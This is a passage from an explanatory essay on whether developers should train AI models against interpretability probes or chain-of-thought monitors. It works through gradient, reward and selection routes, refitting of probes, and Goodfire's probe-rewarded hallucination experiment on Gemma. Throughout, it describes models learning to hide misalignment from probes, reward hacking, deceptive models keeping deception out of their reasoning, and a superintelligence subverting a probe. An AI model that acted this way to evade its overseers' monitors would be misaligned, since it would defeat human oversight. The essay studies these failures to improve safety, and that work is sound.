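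*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) disputes the premise on different grounds. Byrnes agrees that the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. But he thinks the human brain trains on a reading of its own beliefs and mostly avoids the problems. A person can feel distress on learning that a distant friend is suffering, without seeing or hearing it, so some part of the brain must detect an abstract belief and turn it into a reward signal.

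In his account, beliefs survive this because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. As a toy model, he treats desires as a linear function of beliefs:

value of a thought = d · b

Here b stands for the beliefs active in the thought, and d for the weight that desire gives to each. Reward changes d, but the reading comes from b, which learns from whether its predictions come true. As Byrnes puts it, "the loop doesn't close", because the reward does not directly change what the measure reads. A language model has no such division, because the weights that hold what it knows also determine what it does. A penalty on a reading can therefore change the activations from which the reading comes.

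Byrnes corrected himself on 13 February 2026. Suppose the belief system already contains two plans to deceive, A, which sets off the alarm, and B, which does not. The reward cannot directly create B, but if B occurs by chance, the reward will make the system repeat it. A plan partway to B might also earn enough reward to lead the system there. He still considers this much less hopeless than the situation with language models, because the reward cannot directly rewrite the rest of what the system believes.

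A commenter suggested giving language models a similar division with gradient routing, which confines particular updates to particular weights. But the commenter warned that separate weights for beliefs and desires may not exist, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model worse. Byrnes writes that human social instincts often fail in practice, and that his approach might not be viable. His defence shows that the second premise depends on which parts of a system the training can change. It does not support adding a probe penalty to a current language model.

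### The gap hides what matters most

Critics often explain the third premise by analogy with natural selection, saying that training removes the bad tendencies the measure detects and leaves those it cannot detect. In an invented example, each round of ordinary training adds 10 bad tendencies to a model. The measure detects 9 of them, and the developer trains on the measure until those 9 are gone. After 20 rounds, the model has acquired 200 bad tendencies and lost 180. The other 20 remain undetected, so the reading is zero. If the developer had never trained on the measure, all 200 would remain and the reading would be 180.

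Supporters can point out that training cuts the model's bad tendencies from 200 to 20, and that the 20 hidden ones that remain were already in the untrained model. In this version of the example, training on the measure improves the model without adding any hidden tendencies.

Critics can point out that the reading would be zero whether the model had 20 hidden tendencies or none. How much harm this does depends on how the developer responds to the reading. If a reading of 180 would stop the release, the public would be exposed to none of the 200 tendencies, whereas after a reading of zero the developer would release a model with 20. If the developer would have released the model in any case, the public is better off with 20 than with 200. The third premise is therefore partly a claim about the developer, because an informative reading is worth protecting only if the developer is willing to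 act on a bad one.

The example is also more favourable to supporters than the analogy. A developer who knows that the measure detects 9 in 10 tendencies and has recorded 180 removals can work out that about 20 remain. But natural selection also involves inheritance, which the example leaves out, so survivors influence what comes next. To include inheritance, suppose that 1 of the 10 new tendencies is undetectable in the first round, 2 in the second, and so on until all 10 are undetectable from the tenth round onwards.

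| After 20 rounds | Acquired | Removed | Remaining | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the measure | 200 | 0 | 200 | 180 |
| Training, 1 in 10 always undetectable | 200 | 180 | 20 | 0 |
| Training, undetectable share rises | 200 | 45 | 155 | 0 |

With inheritance, 155 tendencies remain. The record of removals is now misleading too, because removals fall from 9 in the first round to none in the tenth, just as they would if the model had stopped acquiring bad tendencies.

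The critics' case is much stronger in the third row than in the second, but which row describes real training cannot be determined from the arithmetic. The arithmetic does suggest that repeatedly training on the measure matters. If the developer completes all 20 rounds first and trains on the measure once at the end, the surviving tendencies cannot influence a later round, and 20 remain even if inheritance is strong. The reading would still be zero, so the developer could not use it to check the result.

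The numbers also give all tendencies equal weight, while the premise concerns the ones that matter most. Nanda thinks much depends on what the developer trains for. He would not worry about using internals to make a model write cleaner code or adapt to a user's language and culture. If training hid a habit of writing clumsy code instead of removing it, the result would be a nuisance, and somebody would notice. Reward hacking is a harder case, because preventing it is useful both commercially and for safety, and he accepts that training against it might damage the ability to detect deception in general.

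The April essay is more optimistic. It expects imperfect measures to leave mostly smaller problems that other measures can still reveal, partly because today's models have little serious misalignment to hide. Yudkowsky had already rejected that kind of reassurance in 2022, writing that some problems may not appear at safe levels of intelligence, or may return at higher levels after a first patch has suppressed them. Good results with present models can't settle this disagreement, since both sides expect them. But such results do make the third premise less urgent for a chatbot that invents citations than for a system that could deliberately deceive its developer.

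### The measure is needed later and cannot be replaced

Yudkowsky argues that when a measure stops being informative, developers of the most capable systems can't rely on watching the model's behavior instead, because a model that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive them.

In the comments on his post, Nanda replied to Schoen that "held out detector" covers many things. "Interpretability is not a single technique that breaks or not", he wrote. Non-linear probes may still work if linear ones fail, and activation oracles may still work if all probes fail. Damage to the reading for one concept may also leave the readings for others intact.

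This is less reassuring if the tools miss the same cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has three tools and each misses 10% of bad cases. All three would miss only 1 bad case in 1,000 if their misses were independent, but 1 in 10 if they missed the same cases. Tools that read the same activations and learned from the same labels will probably fall somewhere in between. Nanda lists as open questions whether training against a probe would also break activation oracles, and whether a new probe fitted to the finished model would work.

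He guesses that the new probe would work if the probe used in training was frozen. He worries more about refreshing the training probe, for example every 100 steps, though this would probably make the method more effective. A frozen probe puts pressure on one particular way of reading a concept, whereas a refreshed probe follows the concept as it moves, so training may favour models whose concepts no probe can easily read.

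One commenter was not convinced. A model under this pressure might improve, move the signal to where a new probe could find it, or move it out of reach of that kind of probe. The commenter argued that if a model has moved the signal once and a new probe can still find it, that is no evidence that the model will next move it out of reach, so refreshing the probe would carry much the same risk as using one in the first place. Nanda replied that repeated refreshing applies far more pressure to "the property of being probeable". This mechanism is plausible, but neither of them offered a measurement.

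For probes, the fourth premise depends on how good future tools become. Nanda knows of no lie detector he trusts, and he does not assume that interpretability will become reliable enough to audit models. The premise is stronger for the chain of thought, which developers already use to catch reward hacking and other misbehaviour. The Frontier Model Forum judges that interpretability methods might one day match or surpass this kind of monitoring but cannot do so yet. Developers can try another tool if training makes a probe unreliable, but they have no comparable substitute for the chain of thought today.

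Even if developers don't train on a measure, it may stop being informative. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that developers should probably not optimise against the chain of thought, but he worries that people see this as a cure-all. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its chain of thought. Mowshowitz shares the concern and tells developers not to make long-term plans that depend on a model failing to realise that someone is reading its reasoning. If the chain of thought is going to stop being informative anyway, protecting it only gains some years of use. Kokotajlo thinks those years are valuable mainly for research, because scientists can compare the training a model received with the reasoning that resulted.

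Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish that developers should never train on interpretability measures, because they describe a drawback without comparing it with the benefit. That comparison depends on what else could make a model safe. Wentworth would like researchers to understand models well enough to write a goal into them directly, without training on a proxy for it. The April essay quotes a pseudonymous writer, williawa, who considers this far harder than finding a direction that is active when a model is reward hacking. Williawa concludes that developers who want to change a model's internals will probably have to do it by training.

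The Frontier Model Forum warns against making chains of thought look nice, but in the same brief it allows for a similar trade. Its example is process supervision, in which a developer rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers. This may require training on the chain of thought, and the Forum accepts that future research could show it to be the right approach even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

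## Gradients, rewards and selection: how strongly each acts on the measure

How much a developer loses by training on a measure depends partly on how the reading affects the model's weights. A developer can differentiate through a probe, add its score to a reward, or use the score only to choose which models to keep. All three methods favour low readings, but they give the training procedure very different amounts of information about how to produce them.

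### A gradient acts on the activations

Write θ for the model's weights and h for the activation that the probe reads. The penalty λ · p(h) depends on θ only through h, so by the chain rule

gradient of the penalty = λ · p(1 − p) · w · ∂h/∂θ

The last factor, ∂h/∂θ, is the rate at which the activation changes with each weight. The gradient therefore gives the direction in which a small change to any weight that feeds into h would lower the score, and the text can stay the same. If an answer contains an invented citation, the gradient pushes the weights towards values that give the same citation a lower score.

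Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a plain-language guide to interpretability, illustrates the result with a network of three neurons that represents cats by the activations 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If training penalises that direction, the network can store the concept in a different one. Williawa argues in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) that gradient descent can change the direction much faster than it can change the large circuits that a behaviour like reward hacking probably depends on.

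A penalty can also remove something the developer wanted to keep. Anthropic found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when its model Claude Mythos Preview acted too aggressively. According to Astral Codex Ten, blocking those features made the model more aggressive, because they also contributed to reasoning such as "This is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it." Anthropic suppressed the features in a finished model rather than training on them, but a gradient penalty on the same features would push in the same direction.

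### A score in the reward is only a number

In reinforcement learning, the model samples an answer y, which earns a task reward R. If the developer subtracts a probe score s with weight λ, the standard policy-gradient update is

change in θ ∝ average over sampled answers of (R − λs − c) · ∇ log π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability the model gives the answer, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely. The constant c is usually the average reward, so answers with above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely. The score s appears only inside the brackets, as part of the number that multiplies ∇ log π(y).

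For example, suppose a model writes two summaries of a court case, with λ = 0.5. The first includes an invented citation, which impresses the grader, so it gets R = 1.0, with s = 0.8. The second has no citation and gets R = 0.9, with s = 0.1. Their total rewards are 0.60 and 0.85. Subtracting the average, 0.725, gives factors of −0.125 and +0.125, so training makes the first summary less likely and the second more likely. The update would be identical if a person had read the summaries and typed in 0.8 and 0.1, so it contains no information about w or about which activations produced the scores.

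When the probe reads the model in training, s also depends on θ, and the exact gradient of the average total reward has a second term:

average of (R − λs) · ∇ log π(y) − λ · average of ∇s(y)

The reward route omits the second term, the gradient through the probe. This matters for the kind of hiding that Astral Codex Ten describes. In a simplified network, one can rotate all the activations and adjust the weights that read them so that every output keeps the same probability. For every answer, ∇ log π(y) is zero along such a change, so the reward update does not push the model in that direction, but the gradient through the probe can.

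Within one batch, all the answers come from the same weights, so differences in their scores come from differences in their text. Using the measure as a reward favours answers that score low, and activations change only as a side effect. Goodfire runs its reward probes on a frozen copy of the model, so changes to the trained model's activations don't affect the score of a given text. The model can lower its score only by writing something different.

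A conventional reward model with a linear final layer is a probe on the last layer. Laboratories have long used such models to provide rewards, and one comment on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* infers from this that "nothing really bad happened to interpretability" as a result. Byrnes likewise sees no sharp line between a model with a probe attached and a model with an extra output.

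Reward models are a weaker precedent than they seem. A reward model normally has its own weights, so the model in training can influence the reward model's activations only by writing different text, as with a frozen copy. And even if a reward model had become badly distorted, developers would not have lost a lie detector.

### Is the reward route safer or only slower?

In 2026 researchers and commentators disagreed about how much protection the missing gradient gives. Williawa argues that it gives a lot if the probe starts out accurate. In his example, a model makes 32 attempts at a task, and a good probe flags 16 of them as reward hacking. Very few of the other 16 are reward hacks that the probe missed, so nearly all the attempts that training reinforces are honest, and training mostly teaches honesty.

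He puts this in terms of variance. Suppose real differences in reward hacking explain 99% of the variation in the probe's score, and failures of the probe explain 1%. If both are equally easy to learn, training will change actual reward hacking proportionally faster than the probe's failures. He accepts Yudkowsky's claim that such training produces both better thoughts and better-hidden ones, but thinks some methods produce far less hiding than others. He ranks four methods from least to most favourable: a gradient through the probe, a score in the reward, a score from a frozen copy, and Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires, though williawa expects the last to be hard to build into language models.

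Critics reply that reinforcement learning is meant for problems without a useful gradient, and it still finds ways to earn high rewards. Both methods reward a dishonest answer that the probe misses, so either can produce one. Critics also argue that what a model does can't be cleanly separated from what happens inside it, because the activations produce each token and each token affects the activations that follow. If the probe misses a dishonest answer, training reinforces the computation that produced it as well as the words.

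On this view, slowness is not clearly an advantage. Pressure to remove a lie that the probe catches also acts more slowly, which gives the model more time to try alternatives. Short training runs may give good results only because they ended early.

How rare the undetected answers are at the start matters less than it may seem. With a KL penalty of strength β and fixed scores, the best possible policy is

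π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp((R − λs)/β)

where π₀ is the reference model. Suppose that π₀ writes one undetected fabrication for every 10,000 honest answers, and that the fabrication earns 1 point more. With β = 0.2, the best policy writes about 1.5 fabrications for every 100 honest answers. With β = 0.1, fabrications outnumber honest answers by about two to one. But if an honest answer earns as much as the fabrication, the ratio stays at 1 to 10,000 however long training continues.

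Training may take a long time to approach this policy. With 32 answers in a batch, a fabrication this rare would appear only about once in 313 batches. The numbers are invented, but they show why williawa's starting point doesn't determine the outcome. His argument describes the first updates well, but the critics are right about what happens if training continues while dishonesty is still rewarded.

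Another comment on Nanda's post guesses that the reward route is worse, because a gradient tends to break only the probe it passes through, while a model that learns from rewards might learn to think in ways that many probes miss. Nanda finds the reward route less concerning, though he thinks it could still break the probe. He says he doesn't know how much harder breaking the probe would be without gradients.

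The algebra supports the defenders' claim that a reward does not push directly on the activations behind an unchanged answer. But this does not protect against answers that the probe misses. The addendum to williawa's post also concedes that the argument probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the probe. Such a system could produce undetected answers on purpose, without waiting for them to occur by chance.

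### Refitting the probe

Activations shift during training, so a frozen probe can lose accuracy even if the model hides nothing. The obvious remedy is to collect new examples every so often and fit the probe again. Comparing the two objectives shows why Nanda worries more about this than about a frozen probe:

frozen probe: choose θ to minimise the score from w₀

refitted probe: choose θ to minimise the score from whichever w currently works best

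The model can satisfy the first objective by moving the concept off one direction, w₀, but a new probe could still find it in many others. Wehner and Fritz recovered high accuracy by retraining their probes after optimisation. The model satisfies the second objective only when no w can detect the concept, which means it has either dropped the concept or encoded it in a way that no linear probe can read.

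An encoding that no linear probe can read without error can be very simple. Suppose two numbers in an activation are each 1 or −1, and the model treats an item as invented when they are equal. The invented cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the genuine ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so every linear probe misclassifies at least one of the four cases, although a probe that multiplies the two numbers classifies them all correctly.

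The developer could therefore switch to a more flexible probe, but its readings would be harder to interpret. *Linear vs non-linear probes for interpretability* argues that the more flexible a probe is, the less a positive result proves about the model and the more it reflects the probe. A flexible probe may compute the answer itself from information that the model never uses in that way.

One argument for refitting is that it closes off the cheapest form of hiding. If moving the concept to another direction no longer lowers the score for long, dropping the unwanted behaviour may become the easier change. A comment on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* proposes taking this further by making the fitting of the probe part of the computation through which the gradient passes. For instance, the probe direction could be

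w(θ) = average h on dishonest examples − average h on honest examples

If training rotates both averages, w rotates with them and the score stays the same, so the gradient does not push towards the rotation. With an ordinary refit every 100 steps, the probe stays fixed between refits, so training rewards the model for moving away from it.

The commenter concedes that the model could still encode the distinction non-linearly, as in the example with two numbers, where both averages are zero and so w is zero. But he doubts that training would usually produce such an encoding, because the model would have to learn a more complicated internal structure from scratch with little gradient to guide it. That guess is reasonable for small amounts of training, but less convincing for a long run in which each refit removes an easier alternative. He offers no measurements to support it.

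Refitting can also harm abilities that developers want to keep. In Astral Codex Ten's cat example, a model that can no longer use its usual concept of a cat may combine other concepts instead, for example by representing a cat as a strange kind of dog. If developers penalise each substitute in turn, they also damage the model's understanding of dogs.

### Discarding models compared with training them until they pass

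Selection does not change any candidate's weights. Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) that this makes it a different kind of optimisation from training, not just a weaker one. In his example, 90% of models come out misaligned, meaning they have aims their developer did not intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to the weights is enough to turn a fail into a pass. If the developer penalises failure during training, MacDermott expects only about 10% of the resulting models to be aligned, as before. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and trains another from a new idea, 50% of those that pass are aligned.

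The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, because the developer samples at random from the models that pass. The 10% is MacDermott's judgment about what gradient descent would do in a bad case, where every misaligned model learns to pass and none improves.

A less extreme example shows how much depends on that judgment. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidate models are misaligned, and that the measure flags 90% of these (180) and 5% of the 800 sound ones (40). The developer can ignore the flags, discard the flagged models, or train each flagged model until it passes. In the last case, assume that half of the flagged misaligned models become sound and half learn to hide their misalignment.

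| Policy | Released | Misaligned | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flags | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Discard flagged models | 780 | 20 | 2.6% |
| Train until each passes | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

Training on the measure is better than ignoring it, but it leaves more than four times the share of misaligned models that discarding flagged models does. If a fraction x of the flagged misaligned models learns to hide, training leaves 20 + 180x misaligned models per 1,000, which matches discarding when x is about 3%. To prefer training, a developer would need to be confident that at least 97% of the flagged misaligned models had really improved, and the test could not confirm this because all of them now pass it.

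A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, sets out the comparison in terms of odds:

odds after passing = P(pass | sound) / P(pass | misaligned) × odds before the test

Here the odds are the number of sound models for each misaligned one. Without training, they are 4 before the test, and the test multiplies them by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, giving 38. Training in the example doubles the initial odds to about 8, but every model now passes, so the test leaves them there. According to the reply, training can still give better final odds if it raises the initial odds by a larger factor than it lowers the test's multiplier.

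This is most plausible early in training, when the model is too weak to fake a good result and its values may still be easy to shape. If early training cuts the misaligned share to 5% and leaves a test that misses half of the misaligned models, the initial odds that a model is aligned are 19 to 1. Passing the test multiplies those odds by 1.9, so about 2.7% of the passing models are misaligned, which is almost as good as discarding in the original example. The reply does not show that early training would have this effect, but it refutes the claim that keeping a measure out of training always gives a safer model.

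Discarding has a weakness too, because candidates are rarely independent. In the extreme case, the 20% is the chance that a company's training recipe makes every model misaligned. If the company reruns the recipe until a model passes, even a bad recipe will eventually produce one that the measure misses, so the company releases a misaligned model 20% of the time, just as if it had ignored the flags. But after three failures in a row, the odds are more than 1,400 to 1 that the recipe is bad, assuming the measure errs independently on each run. The reply therefore recommends using failures to decide which training ideas to abandon.

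In practice, cost may decide whether a developer discards a model that fails the test or trains it until it passes. MacDermott's developer would need between five and six runs on average to get one pass, which would cost over $55 billion at the reply's example price of $10 billion per run. A company with money for only one run cannot discard a failed model and train another. If its model fails the test in the 20% example, the chance that the model is misaligned is 82%. Training the model until it passes halves this to 41%, which is still far too high for a model that now passes the test.

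### How repeated audits become training

After a bad audit, most developers would probably change some data, train a little more and run the audit again rather than throw away an expensive model. Each fix may be small, and the measure never enters the loss or the reward. But if the developer repeats the process until the model passes, the measure still influences the weights, because the developer uses it to decide which changes to keep.

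In the earlier example, suppose each small fix makes 5% of the flagged misaligned models sound, teaches 5% to hide their misalignment, and leaves 90% flagged. After one round, 9 of the 180 flagged models are hiding it. After ten rounds, 59 are, and once every model passes, 90 are. Adding the 20 that the measure missed at the start gives 110 misaligned models in 1,000, the same 11% as training each model directly until it passes. Smaller steps only delay this result, because at every step a flagged model is as likely to start hiding as to become sound.

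Choosing the lowest-scoring of many candidates also adds pressure, even without small fixes. *Q-Probe* (2024) uses a simple linear function of a model's internal representation to choose among several answers. It shows theoretically that, as the number of answers grows, this becomes equivalent to maximising the probe's score under a KL constraint, the same kind of objective as in the reward route. MacDermott acknowledges that validation in ordinary machine learning is not pure random sampling either, because developers usually look for the highest score and let earlier scores guide their next attempt. He says this can lead to overfitting to the validation test, but that in practice overfitting is much less of a problem than with a training objective.

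Audits need not lead to hiding at the same rate as direct training, because the effect depends on what the developer fixes. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* describes a cautious approach in which the developer watches a measure of reward hacking during training and halts when it rises. Researchers then look for the tasks the model has just learned to cheat on, repair those tasks and any others with the same fault, and restart from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began. The commenter argues that a model could still learn to cheat undetectably, but only by chance, since training never rewarded it for evading the measure.

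This is a good argument when there is only one repair. The repair removes the reward for cheating and the rewind discards the weights that had learned to cheat, so the model is less likely to learn to cheat in the next run, whether or not the measure would detect it. Over many repairs, chance matters more, because the developer repeatedly rewinds runs where the measure rises and continues runs where it stays low. The developer therefore repairs only the faulty tasks that teach detectable cheating, and the rest stay in use.

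Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* nevertheless counts iterating against a detector, or even training against one, among the benefits of detecting misalignment, since researchers could use it to study how to prevent or remove misalignment. It adds that a more robust detector would make this more useful. In the example of small fixes, a more robust detector would lower the share of models that hide from it at each step.

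## Experiments that used model internals in training

Researchers can work out from a formula which changes would raise a probe's score, but they need an experiment to find out which of those changes a real model makes. In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues published such an experiment, using probes to reward Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, for retracting or correcting made-up facts. All seven authors worked at Goodfire, which promotes this way of training, so it matters how they measured success.

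### From labelled claims to a reward

The experiment used Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma wrote four answers to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro then picked out every checkable claim, such as a name, a date or a citation, and searched the web to label it as supported or not. Gemini labeled each claim twice, and a claim with two different labels counted as undecided. The answers contained about five million claims, an average of 65 per answer, and 23% of the claims were unsupported.

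The researchers trained two probes on these labels. One marks where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is invented. Both combine activations from several tokens, because the same date can be right in one sentence and wrong in another. The second probe reached an AUC of 0.94 on held-out answers. Together the two probes act as a monitor.

When the monitor's estimated probability that a claim is invented reaches 0.7, Gemma receives a new prompt that presents the answer as a student's work and points to the doubtful claim. Gemma must then maintain, retract or correct the claim in a short continuation. Before training, only 15% of Gemma's attempted corrections were successful, as judged by Gemini, although 69% of its retractions withdrew the actual error.

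Two further probes learned to reproduce Gemini's grades, one for retractions and one for corrections. They supplied the reward during reinforcement learning:

- An unreadable or badly formatted response earned −0.2.
- A response that stood by the claim, or was too vague to be useful, earned nothing.
- A good retraction earned its probe's score, scaled down by about a third.
- A good correction earned its probe's score, up to 0.95.

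Retractions earned less reward than fixes because they are easier, but Gemma still relied on them heavily early in training. After 60 steps, it correctly retracted 50% of the invented claims that the monitor caught, up from 13%, but fixed fewer than 3%. The researchers had included an adjustable penalty that favoured three fixes for every two retractions, and by step 360 the model was retracting 36% and fixing 17%.

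A frozen copy of the original Gemma supplied the activations for the reward probes and judged whether each response was readable and specific. The researchers added a KL penalty but replaced its reference model with the current model every 192 steps, so the trained model could drift further from the original over the whole run.

Training ran for 360 steps of 32,768 responses each, or about 11.8 million in total. The researchers estimate that using Gemini for the first 300 steps would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees alone. Computing the rewards from probes cost about $3,818, hence the roughly 90-fold saving that Goodfire advertises. The comparison leaves out the initial cost of labelling five million claims.

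### Where the 58% comes from

With the monitor running and best-of-32 sampling, the trained model was 58% less likely to invent facts than the original. For each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 responses. The researchers took the most common action among them and used the matching reward probe to choose the highest-scoring response of that kind. That response went into the answer, and the model continued writing from there. A single response per claim would have given almost the same reduction, about 57% by the paper's counts.

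The counts also show where the reduction arose. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

| | Invented claims per answer | Reduction from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with its responses placed in the text | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after crediting resolved errors | 7.4 | 58% |

Training alone therefore contributed 10 points. Another 35 came from placing retractions and corrections in the text, which changed what the model wrote next. A model tends to continue more cautiously after text such as "actually, let me check that". The last 13 points came from responses that resolved the flagged error, net of the harm done where the monitor had flagged a true claim.

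Much of this reduction does not require training on a probe. The original Gemma already invented about 31% less when it ran with the same monitor and had its own responses placed in the text. Training raised the reduction to 58%, which is a real improvement but a much smaller one than the headline figure suggests. A user who ran the trained model without the monitor would get only the 10% reduction.

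The researchers also tried a simpler method, fine-tuning Gemma directly on the responses they had collected to train the reward probes. In a single run, this gave a 39% reduction with the monitor and none without it. In an earlier version of the project, they had Gemma grade its own responses in words and used those grades as the reward, but that model invented more than before. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the quality of a response that Gemma could not reliably express as a score.

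Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers about half the time (50.9%). Scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed, though the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

### Who graded the result, and did the probes still work?

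Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the labels for the probes and graded the final answers, using the same prompts and tools for both. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of claim, the probes learn to accept it, training rewards it, and the final grade counts it as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, partly by running their own web searches, but their account of these checks doesn't include an agreement rate. Grades from people or from an unrelated model would have been much stronger evidence.

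Some of Gemini's grades also look generous. In a medical answer, the model gave a traffic collision "on I-95 at Exit 27" as an example cause of severe blood loss. Its correction dropped the collision and said that internal bleeding or dehydration can cause low blood volume. Gemini graded this as fixed, although the model had replaced the invented detail with a true but general statement.

A clearer fault in the reward was that it covered only two of the model's three possible actions, with nothing for standing by a claim. The original Gemma had stood by between 29% and 43% of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged, but the trained model stood by almost none. Since the monitor raised about one false alarm per answer, the trained model withdrew or changed roughly one true claim each time. The 58% figure already deducts this damage, but the damage is a small example of a model learning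 to do what is rewarded instead of what the developer intended.

The model also sometimes retracted too much. In one answer, it invented facts about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known US Supreme Court decision, and then retracted them by suggesting that the case did not exist. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken retraction near the beginning derailed the rest, with the model repeatedly making statements and retracting them.

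The probes still worked well after training. When the monitor read the trained model's own activations, it found 61% of the invented claims, compared with 62% for the original model, and 88% of its flags were correct. This was a fairly easy test, because training had never directly rewarded a low score from these probes.

The test of the reward probes was harder, because the model had trained on their scores. The researchers used the probes to choose the best of 32 responses, first with activations from the frozen copy and then with activations from the trained model. In both cases, the chosen responses resolved about 55% of the correctly flagged claims, so the probes could still rank responses using the trained model's activations. This is good evidence against the prediction that training on a probe always ruins it.

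The experiment is weaker evidence that the frozen copy kept the probes working. The paper doesn't compare it with a run in which the reward probes read the model in training, so the same probes might have kept working without a copy. The model could also earn a reward honestly on almost every claim by admitting that it was unsure, so it had little need to fool the probe. The rate of successful fixes was still rising when training stopped, and the researchers acknowledge that with more optimisation, evading the probe might become easier than learning the behaviour.

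Both tests also cover only probes for invented facts, so they don't show whether the run affected readings of other concepts, such as deception, or whether a different kind of tool would find something these probes missed.

### Not fighting backprop

In Goodfire's February essay, McGrath draws on this and other work to argue that many attempts to use interpretability in training fail because they push against what the data teaches. He calls the alternative "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients). In his pirate example, deleting the pirate feature's part of the gradient fails for this reason.

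A small calculation shows how the model learns the voice anyway. Let a be the strength of the pirate voice that comes through the labelled feature, and b the strength that comes through the rest of the network. The training text calls for a total strength of 1, so the loss is

L = ½ · (1 − a − b)²

Both a and b start at zero and have the same gradient, −(1 − a − b). With a step size of 0.1, each closes a tenth of the remaining gap at every step, so together they close a fifth. After 20 steps, the model has learned 99% of the voice.

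If the developer deletes the gradient for a, the labelled feature stays at zero, but b still closes a tenth of the gap at every step. The model learns 88% of the voice after 20 steps and about 99% after 40. The intervention halves the speed of learning, and its only other effect is that a probe on the labelled feature reads zero while the model talks like a pirate. The result is obfuscation, even though the loss didn't include a probe score.

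As long as the text contains pirate speech, the task requires the concept. A method that does not work against training has to change this. It can supply the concept from outside, so that the model does not have to learn it (preventative steering), or let the model learn it in a place where the developer can later remove it (gradient routing). It can also make the concept useless for the task, as long as the model has another way to learn what the developer wants (concept ablation fine-tuning). McGrath lists all three methods among Goodfire's inspirations.

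### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Researchers have tested some of these methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) proposes that the model already represents a badly behaved character, and that adopting this character is an easy way to get better at predicting bad code. The developer would prefer the model to learn only the narrow behavior in the examples, or nothing.

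Concept ablation fine-tuning blocks the shortcut. First, the developer uses an interpretability method such as a sparse autoencoder to find the direction v of the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, every activation h at the chosen layers then becomes

h′ = h − (v · h) v

where v has length 1. This subtracts whatever part of h lies along v, so later layers receive no information in that direction. Activating the concept more strongly no longer helps the model predict the training text, and training has no reason to strengthen it. When fine-tuning ends, the developer takes the projection away and runs the model normally. At no point does the loss reward a lower reading.

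Casademunt and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Drake and Eberstadt report that it reduced the misaligned answers that followed training on insecure code roughly tenfold in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. These are large effects, and the problem is hard because nothing in the training examples states a harmful intent.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026), a follow-up, shows that the projection's effect depends heavily on where it acts. Nadaf, an independent researcher, had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. He used the differences in activations to find a small set of directions before any harmful fine-tuning.

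When he removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. In a separate pair of runs, he removed the directions from the weight gradients instead, and the share was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. McGrath's principle predicts this difference between the two methods. A likely reason is that when only updates along a direction are blocked, later layers can still learn to respond more strongly to whatever is already there, whereas removing the direction from the activations leaves them nothing to respond to. The comparison is imperfect because the two pairs of runs trained different parts of the network.

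The successful version also appeared to stop the model from learning anything from the bad advice. The score for how well the model had learned the narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf cautions that this score comes from the same judge's scale as the misalignment rate, so any method that makes answers better behaved will lower it. But the drop also makes sense if giving reckless advice requires the concept of a reckless adviser. A developer who wants to keep the trained skill can use this method only if the skill doesn't depend on the removed concept.

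A model that gives no harmful answers after such training may lack the disposition, or it may have lost the ability to represent a bad character at all. In the second case, a probe for that character would detect nothing. Nadaf did not run the measurement that would distinguish these possibilities. In his closest test, he edited a model's weights after fine-tuning to remove the directions, then extracted them again. The directions were still readable because this edit had failed. About 97% of the structure lay in the space the edit was meant to clear, and the same small push as before was enough to bring back the misalignment.

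A direction found on one dataset may also fail on another. Drake and Eberstadt took a 32-billion-parameter model that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice and removed its own persona direction while it answered questions. Misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing the direction found in models trained on insecure code did not reduce the misalignment. Nadaf's directions overlapped much more between subjects, perhaps because he derived them from prompts rather than from the answers of misaligned models. A developer who doesn't know in advance what kind of misalignment the data will produce would need directions that transfer between datasets.

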